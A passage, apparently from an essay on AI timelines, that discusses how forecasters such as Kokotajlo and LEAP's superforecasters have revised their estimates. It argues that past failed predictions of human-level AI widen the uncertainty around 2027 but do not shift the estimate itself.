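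Forecasters also learn. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact. It would be a mistake to adjust again for an error that people have already corrected. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had good reason to discount confident predictions of human-level AI, but people who still applied the same discount in 2022 missed what language models were about to do.

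Kokotajlo's own forecasts have been both too slow and too fast. The scorer of his 2021 scenario thought it underestimated AI's abilities, while AI 2027 predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. He then moved his dates later, and in November 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved them earlier.

The early failures also call for caution, because until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Simon's forecast for 1985 has failed, but nobody can yet show that a forecast for 2100 is wrong, even if it is seventy years too late. So the long list of failed predictions would look much the same whether human-level AI is two years away or two hundred. The list shows that confident people have often been wrong about the date, which is a good reason to put a wide range around 2027 but not to move the estimate earlier or later.
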